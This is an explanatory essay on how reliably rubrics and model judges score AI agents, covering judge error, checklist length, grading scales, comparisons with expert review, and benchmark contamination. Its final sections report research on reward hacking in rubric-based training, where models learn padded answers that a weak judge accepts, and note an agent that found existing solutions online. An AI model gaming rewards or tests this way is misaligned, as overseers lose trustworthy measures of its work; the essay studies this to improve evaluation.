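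For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically convincing if one treats the two scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the required difference to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs therefore help more when comparing agents than when estimating one agent's average.

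In one SWE-bench Verified example, which compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the noise from tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from runs. Developers who test small changes to one model are in a similar position, so repeating runs is probably a better first step for them than adding new tasks.

### Errors that no number of items will remove

An average can be very steady and still wrong. Suppose an agent truly meets 90% of its rubric items, and the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction. The judge accepts 95% of the items that the agent met and 5% of those that it missed, so the expected score is

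$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The number of items isn't part of this calculation. Using ten times as many would make the score vary less around 0.86 but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.90. An error rate of 5% is about right for the best judges that RuVerBench tested on research reports, but too low for the best ones it tested on coding runs.

Errors of this kind move scores closer together but usually don't change the ranking. An agent with a true score of 0.80 would get 0.77, and a gap of 10 points between agents would shrink to 9. Real judges can also make one kind of error more often than the other. In Zhu's experiment, the judge accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Such a judge would raise low scores much more than high ones, turning a true 0.50 into 0.55 and a true 0.90 into 0.91.

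Similarly, raising the pass mark on *EverydayBench* from 75% to 90% cut the pass rate over all runs from 53.9% to 18.4% but barely changed the ranking. Its correlation with the ranking at the official mark of 85% stayed at 0.94 or higher.

Rankings are less trustworthy if the judge favours some agents over others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers to find out how much this matters. Dozens of systems answered each set of questions, and nine model judges each graded every answer three times, giving it a single grade from 0 to 5 each time. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems, and the conventional target is 0.8.

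With one judge, reliability approaches a ceiling as the number of questions grows, because more questions average out the noise from the questions but not the judge's leaning towards particular systems. On the chatbot test MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.798 for a panel of six current judges and 0.600 when the panel also included three others, among them a weak model and an outdated one. For the six current judges, the ceilings on the other three sets of questions ranged from 0.83 to 0.93.

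The formula above has no term for this kind of favouritism, so it makes a benchmark with a single judge look more reliable than it is. Anand's judges gave one overall grade, however, and the ceiling rose sharply, to 0.986, when they picked the better of two answers instead. Yes-or-no items might raise it too, though the experiment didn't test them.

Some judges are also stricter than others, which is another reason to compare only scores from the same judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in strictness between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench averages at the default settings.

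### Why long checklists fail good work

Under all-pass scoring, where a task counts only if every item passes, a single wrong verdict can spoil a perfect run. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of met items and its errors are independent, the chance that a perfect run survives $n$ items is $0.95^n$:

| Items | Perfect run marked perfect | Run that misses one item marked perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
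| 7 | 70% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 36 | 16% | 0.8% |

*Claw-Eval* averages about seven items per task and *JobBench* about 36, though neither uses a plain all-pass score. For a perfect run to have a 90% chance of passing all 36 items, the judge could wrongly fail only about 0.3% of them, assuming its errors are independent. Correlated errors make averaging less useful, but they do less harm to an all-pass score. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of items and those errors all fell on the same 5% of runs, 95% of perfect runs would pass, regardless of the number of items.

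Few experiments vary the number of items directly. In the clearest one, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, lengthened checklists step by step, keeping the earlier checks each time. They used reports on the security of invented cloud systems, with 24 correct reports and 48 that each had a planted flaw. They also used two sets of summaries and answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, and work had to pass every check:

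| Material | Checks | Good work passed | Flawed work caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports, checks written by a person | 2 | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| | 4 | 95.8% | 74.0% |
| | 6 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Summaries of conversations, checks written by a model | 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| | 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| | 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Answers and news summaries, checks written by a model | 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
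| | 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| | 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

For the security reports, each added check caught more flaws without failing any more good work. For the answers and news summaries, going from three checks to ten lowered the share of good work that passed by 36 points and raised the share of flawed work caught by at most 4 points. A second checklist for the security reports, written by a model, did worse still, passing 20.8% of correct reports with four checks and 4.2% with twelve.

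Most of these losses came from unfair checks rather than random errors by the judge. Many of the model's checks included requirements that weren't in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. One check for the answers prohibited conclusions that went beyond the source, although answering a question from several passages requires some such conclusions and the human annotators had accepted them. The judge applied these checks largely as written. Because a response must pass every check, each additional unfair check further reduces its chance of success.

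Relaxing the rule helped more than rewording the checks. With another set of model-written checks for the security reports, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Having a model review and reword the checks over three rounds left the share at 5.6%.

This is good evidence that the content of an added item matters more than the number of items. However, it concerns short written work and measures pass rates instead of repeatability. No published experiment seems to have graded the same long agent runs with rubrics of different lengths and checked how stable the ranking of agents is.

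### Do smaller items help graders agree?

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared broad and narrow criteria on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with positive points for things like correct advice and negative points for dangerous mistakes. The experiment had model judges from the Qwen family choose between a good and a bad reply in four conditions:

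| Condition | What the judge used |
|---|---|
| No rubric | A single score |
| Axis level | Five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness |
| Cluster level | 37 criteria shared by many conversations |
| Conversation level | The criteria physicians had written for that conversation |

The judges picked the good reply most accurately when they used criteria written for that conversation. With broader criteria, they often tied the two replies by marking both as satisfactory. A specific criterion such as "Does the reply ask how long the fever has lasted?" (an invented example) may separate two replies that both satisfy an easier one like "Is the reply complete?"

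The test favoured specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good replies, and a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy rubrics from unrelated conversations, so a bad reply could seem generally competent but miss the patient's problem. The conditions also differed in the number, scope and subject of the criteria, so the gain may come more from the criteria's relevance than from their size. The experiment measured whether judges could tell good replies from bad ones, but it didn't measure whether they gave the same score twice.

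*RubricsTree* (2026), another study of health assistants, replaced general principles with a tree of small yes-or-no items, and agreement between its judge and six experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. The new rubric probably also contained more medical detail, so here too the size of the items explains only part of the gain.

Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria does much less on its own. In Han and Kim (2026), *Agreement Without Alignment*, five model judges scored news summaries using either the original guideline or the same guideline split into a list of smaller criteria. With the list, their agreement fell from 0.577 to 0.556, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On HealthBench, it fell from 0.375 to 0.358. The judges still gave one score per quality, so this tests the rubric's layout, not separate grading of each item.

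Han and Kim also had a model rewrite the clauses that the judges disagreed about most. On the news summaries, the clearer wording raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 over the original guideline but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) scored school essays both as a whole and on separate qualities such as organization and word choice. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human graders was 0.44 for the overall score and 0.36 to 0.50 for the separate qualities. Adding examples and context raised the correlations for the separate qualities to 0.47 to 0.55, but had no consistent effect for a Llama model. Examples and context helped GPT-4o more than splitting the score did, which fits the other results, though both models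 are now old.

Graders sometimes disagree for reasons that have little to do with how the items are written. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on yes-or-no criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and differences between criteria explained only about 4–7% of the variation in disagreement. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the borderline ones.

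When a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. A builder can therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, such as the invoice company's rule on disputed bills, but careful graders will still disagree about a borderline email.

### Two grades or five?

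Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested grade levels on 101 research questions with 2,593 expert-written items. Nine people and three model judges graded reports from three commercial research agents as satisfying each item fully, partly or not at all. To get two levels, Sharma and colleagues then counted every "partly" as "not". They measured agreement with the macro F1 score, which averages how well a judge identifies each grade and is 1 for a perfect judge:

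| Grade levels | Agreement between people and model judges |
|---|---|
| Two | 0.72–0.76 |
| Three | 0.53–0.57 |

Part of this gap arises because guessing scores higher when there are fewer levels. If the grades were equally common, guessing would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Measured from those baselines, the judges got 43–52% of the way to perfect agreement with two levels and 29–35% with three. The gap is smaller on this measure but still clear, so "partly satisfied" seems to be a hard grade to agree on.

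The choice between two and three grade levels did not affect the ranking. Google's agent scored 67.7% with three levels and 61.5% with two, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. With only three agents, this is weak evidence that the number of levels never affects rankings. Adding short examples to the items raised two-level agreement by one to three points, while having a model expand and rephrase the items lowered it from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

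More levels can still be useful for qualities that come in degrees. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a five-point scale made judges modestly more reliable on qualities such as how natural a dialogue sounds. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further.

A scale is risky when a benchmark needs a firm pass mark, because judges differ in how readily they give top marks. When Asgari and colleagues had three models grade security reports on a general scale from 1 to 5 and required a 5 to pass, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. With hand-written yes-or-no checks, all three passed at least 95.8%. For most requirements, two levels with a precise description are safer. If partly meeting a requirement matters, the builder can often split the item in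 two.

### When to add items, tasks or runs

An item is worth adding when the rubric leaves out something a competent professional would insist on, or when one item bundles requirements that an agent can meet separately. Both changes improve what the score measures and show developers where an agent fails. Longer rubrics also make sense when the score for a single task matters, as when a company tests an agent on one job it wants to automate. Under all-pass scoring, an item that no expert would miss if it were removed is harmful because it gives the judge one more chance to fail good work.

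New tasks are the better way to support a claim about a whole kind of work, such as bookkeeping. They are expensive because experts have to write and check each one, and halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The new tasks also have to differ from the old ones. A hundred versions of the invoice task would show precisely how well an agent chases invoices, but little about how well it does the rest of a bookkeeper's job.

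Repeated runs are useful for comparing agents on the same tasks and for testing any claim about dependability. They need no new expert work, though they can be slow and expensive for long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the difference that matters. If a developer expects a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, one run of each version will rarely be enough to show whether it occurred.

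A small pilot can guide the choice. A builder could run an agent three times on each of 30 tasks, have the judge grade each run twice, and compare the variation between tasks, runs and gradings. People would also have to grade a sample, because a judge that repeats its mistakes will still look consistent. If the judge often grades higher than they do, or often lower, the builder should fix the judge or the wording of the items before paying for more tasks, runs or gradings.

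## When does a high rubric score fail to mean usable work?

Work with a high rubric score can still be unusable if the rubric omits something the user needs, or if an agent can meet the items without doing the job properly. Automated tests have the same weakness. In a 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for how strictly they judged human work.

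### High scores on the invoice task

Each of these runs could score well on the seven-item invoice rubric, but a bookkeeper would have good reason to complain:

| Problem with the rubric | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| It omits a requirement | The agent demands money from a customer whose message in the mailbox proves that they paid yesterday |
| An agent can meet an item without doing the work | The log has an entry for every contact, but each one says only "emailed customer" |
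| A quality belongs to the whole job | The emails use invoice numbers, the log uses names and the summary uses amounts, so nobody can match them up |
| Experts disagree about good work | Every email is firm, which one bookkeeper likes and another thinks will lose customers |
| The weights don't match the cost of errors | The agent does everything else right but emails a customer who disputes the bill |

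Experts can disagree even when they share a rubric. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts scored business ideas on six qualities using a written description of each score level, but still applied different assumptions and thresholds. If two bookkeepers disagree about the tone of an email, averaging their scores may favour a lukewarm version that neither would send.

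Some invented costs show how badly weights can mislead. Suppose one agent always forgets the log and the summary sheet, so it scores 0.80. The bookkeeper spends 15 minutes adding them, at a cost of $10. A second agent does everything right on four runs in five, but on the fifth it drafts an email to a customer who disputes the bill. Its average score is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$$

If the bookkeeper trusts the drafts and sends them, and each wrong email has a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer worth $5,000, the second agent costs the company an average of $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 5{,}000 = \$100$ per run. That is ten times what the first agent costs, even though the second agent has the higher score. A gate on disputed accounts would only lower its average score to 0.80, level with the first agent's. To rank the two correctly, the builder would have to estimate what each mistake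 costs, which differs from one company to the next.

### The right answer without the work

In November 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, published *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide that includes a clear example of an incomplete rubric. The guide advises builders to start from existing tasks and put their effort into expert knowledge and validation. In the example, a physics lab wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A Raman spectrum is a curve with several peaks that records how a material scatters laser light. The agent should fit a mathematical curve to each peak, then report a ratio that indicates how many defects the sample has.

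*Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the guide, reports that when the builders tested their grader, a simple script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. The script read the height of each peak without fitting anything. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The builders then fixed this by adding an item that checks the fitted values for each peak.

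The script might be enough for a lab that only needs the ratio from clean spectra, but the ratio alone was weak evidence that an agent could analyse the lab's own measurements. The eight spectra were synthetic, and peak heights are a poorer guide when real peaks overlap or the signal is noisy. The invoice task would have the same weakness if its rubric checked only the total owed, since the total can be right when the agent overcharges one customer and undercharges another.

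Low scores need the same scrutiny. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 runs, but only two of those failures came from a bad fit. In the other 11, according to the run records, it left no results file, so the failure count does not by itself show trouble with the physics.

### Code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automated tests with a review of the whole piece of work. *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the runs by hand and judged that none of the code could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

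Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these had a fault in its core behaviour that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or similar matters. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

None of the four passing runs was acceptable, but four is a small sample. If half of all passing runs were acceptable, a reviewer would still reject all four one time in 16. METR's own staff also reviewed the runs, and both projects have unusually high standards.

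METR (2026) fixed several of these problems in a follow-up. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes those projects accept, reviewed 296 fixes that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. The models were Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. Of the fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

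METR also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had really accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't prove that a fix is bad. METR reported the results both ways:

| Measure | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks passed or merged | 34.9 points |
| The same, with merge rates divided by 0.68 so that human fixes score 100% | 24.2 points |

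Even when METR counted every fix that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, scores still fell by roughly half. The tests seemed to reject valid fixes only rarely. METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting fixes: the fix didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Tracking these reasons shows progress that test scores don't measure. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of fixes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but hardly any more were mergeable because many of the new passes were badly written. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes rose only from 60 to 63, but code quality clearly improved.

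These results don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. All five models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. METR found that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this trend is weak. Among models that were the best of their time, the estimate falls to 4.1 points a year, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

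### Judging the whole deliverable

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of missing rubric items by not using a rubric. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes one with 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, advertisements and 3D models, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's. They decide by majority whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

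Scores are low but rising quickly. These come from Scale Labs and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| System | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. The three newest systems had a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was also larger, at $150 per project compared with $50 for the other two. Stronger models have come out since. The standard is also strict, because a client might accept slightly worse work for much less money.

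Reviewing the work as a whole can catch problems that a rubric item misses. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. The work would still have passed an item such as "includes a realistic picture of the bathroom." Scale Labs found broadly similar inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views, in 14.8% of the earlier failures it analyzed.

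Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but that figure means little when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate on projects that at least one evaluator accepted would be more useful.

### The reply from rubric users

Benchmark builders still have good reasons to use rubrics, because judgments of the whole work are expensive, vary between experts, and don't show what went wrong.

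The Remote Labor Index illustrates the expense. Scale Labs says manual grading makes it difficult to test new agents often, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judge that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted its threshold until it matched human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had an overall pass rate of 3.3%. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

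| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help compare them but can't measure how much work they can do. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to the fact that judging a 3D model requires operating professional software well, which is also hard for the agents. A rubric with narrower questions might have helped in some of these cases, for instance by requiring the judge to inspect the model's geometry.

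Judgments of a whole piece of work can vary considerably. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. A developer also can't tell what to fix from a verdict of "not acceptable" alone. METR addressed this by asking maintainers for reasons, which is close to using a short rubric after the fact.

Experts can also overlook things that a rubric would catch. *BankerToolBench* asked bankers which of two deliverables they preferred and compared their choices with the rubric scores. The choices matched the scores extremely well when GPT-5.4 was compared with the much weaker Grok 4, and less well when it was compared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were closer to its own. When later asked about criteria they might have forgotten, many bankers admitted to missing critical ones, such as whether key values in a spreadsheet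 came from formulas. The question was rather leading, but a spreadsheet full of pasted numbers is a serious fault in banking and is easy to miss on a quick look.

### A direct test with lawyers

The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 legal tasks from the company Harvey and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality for each. The study varied the instructions to create the levels, and a lawyer with over 30 years of experience confirmed that the differences resembled those between junior lawyers' work. Practising lawyers then scored the documents with Harvey's expert-written rubrics and, separately, chose the better of two documents.

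| | Rubric | Choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Success on individual judgments | 0.542 | 0.669 |

Choosing between documents also took less than half the time, and language models showed the same pattern as graders. However, the correlation of 0.908 depends on combining several lawyers' choices. A single choice matched the intended order only about two times in three, so one expert's preference is unreliable.

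The study changes two things at once, because lawyers with a rubric checked one document against a list while the others compared two whole documents. People are generally better at comparing two things than at rating one, and Anand found that model judges were too. A fairer test of rubrics would include lawyers who gave each document a single overall grade and others who compared two documents item by item. The result may also depend on how Yang and colleagues created the three levels. If all three documents made the required legal points and differed mainly in clarity or judgment, a rubric about legal points would have done little to distinguish them.

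A correlation of 0.150 is very low for rubrics that legal experts wrote and other legal experts reviewed. This is a concern for anyone who uses such scores to choose between two good agents. *BankerToolBench* supports this concern, since rubric scores and preferences agreed less when the agents were close.

Builders can score every run with the rubric and have experts judge a small sample as whole pieces of work. For the invoice task, bookkeepers might look at 50 runs that scored above 0.90 and say which ones they would use. If they reject 20, their reasons probably include items missing from the rubric. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, similarly recommends trying rubrics out with human judges before release, and publishing an average along with results that help diagnose failures.

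### When rubrics become training targets

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any mismatch between what the rubric rewards and good work matters more in training than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns points.

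Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies separately graded the answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the items that the training judge had just begun to accept, and counted how many all three outside judges rejected:

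| Training judge | Subject | Newly accepted items that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21% throughout |
| Strong | Science | 19–28% throughout |

When the model was trained with the weak judge, its training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, which uses different rubrics, this model's score peaked at step 200 and a quarter of the improvement was gone by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training. In 36% of the wrongly accepted rubric items, the answer met only some of the item's parts, which is another reason to keep items small.

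A better judge could not make up for a bad rubric. Even after training with the strong judge, judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. The answers had become more complete, but less correct, concise and relevant. Most rubric items rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalized padding. An agent trained on a similar invoice rubric might learn to write emails that mention every fee, deadline and payment method but are too long for customers to finish reading.

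The experiment used short answers from a small model instead of long agent runs, and the judges without rubrics were also language models with their own preferences. But Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar pattern in chat, science and medicine. As the total rubric score rose during training, scores on some qualities fell. Models favoured the qualities the rubric covered most heavily. By this logic, if five items in the invoice rubric covered the emails and one covered disputed accounts, training would tend to improve the emails first.

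Researchers have proposed several defences. Xia and colleagues compare answers on each quality separately, so that a quality with many items can't outweigh the others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to fit one fixed list. Every 20 steps, it also has a stronger judge from another model family regrade answers to unfamiliar questions, to measure how much the training judge overrates them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, on the grounds that the other methods leave the faults in place. That is true of leaving out items at random, which can't add a missing requirement.

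Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training score was not a useful warning sign, since it peaked at or near the end of every run.

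### Hidden items and fresh tasks

Publishing a benchmark can weaken it even if nobody trains on it deliberately. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original developers' solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. By February 2026, OpenAI was calling SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated".

The usual defence is to keep tasks private. The Remote Labor Index publishes 10 of its projects and uses the other 230 for official scores. According to Park, private tests or withheld answers make up 60% of the index that Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. Google DeepMind has tried "double-blind" tests, in which the model's owner can't see the questions and the tester can't see the model's weights.

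Keeping a benchmark's tasks and tests secret also hides mistakes in them. Outside researchers found many of the flaws in SWE-bench because they could read its tasks and tests. Ghosh and colleagues therefore suggest that builders keep the test questions private but publish the harness, the grading method and the reasoning behind the tasks. Independent auditors could examine the private questions under a confidentiality agreement.

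Hidden items must still be fair, unlike the tests in the pylint task. A builder can show developers five of the seven invoice items and keep the other two hidden until the final test. If scores rise on the five and stay flat on the two, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the items developers saw rather than to do the whole job.

Fresh tasks protect better against memorised answers. A builder could give the invoice task new customers, dates and disputes every few months. But a lower score on the new version might mean either that agents had memorised the old one or that the new one is harder. To find out which, the builder can have people do both versions, or test an older model that finished training before either version existed. If that model does equally well on both, a newer model's drop is more likely to come from memorisation.
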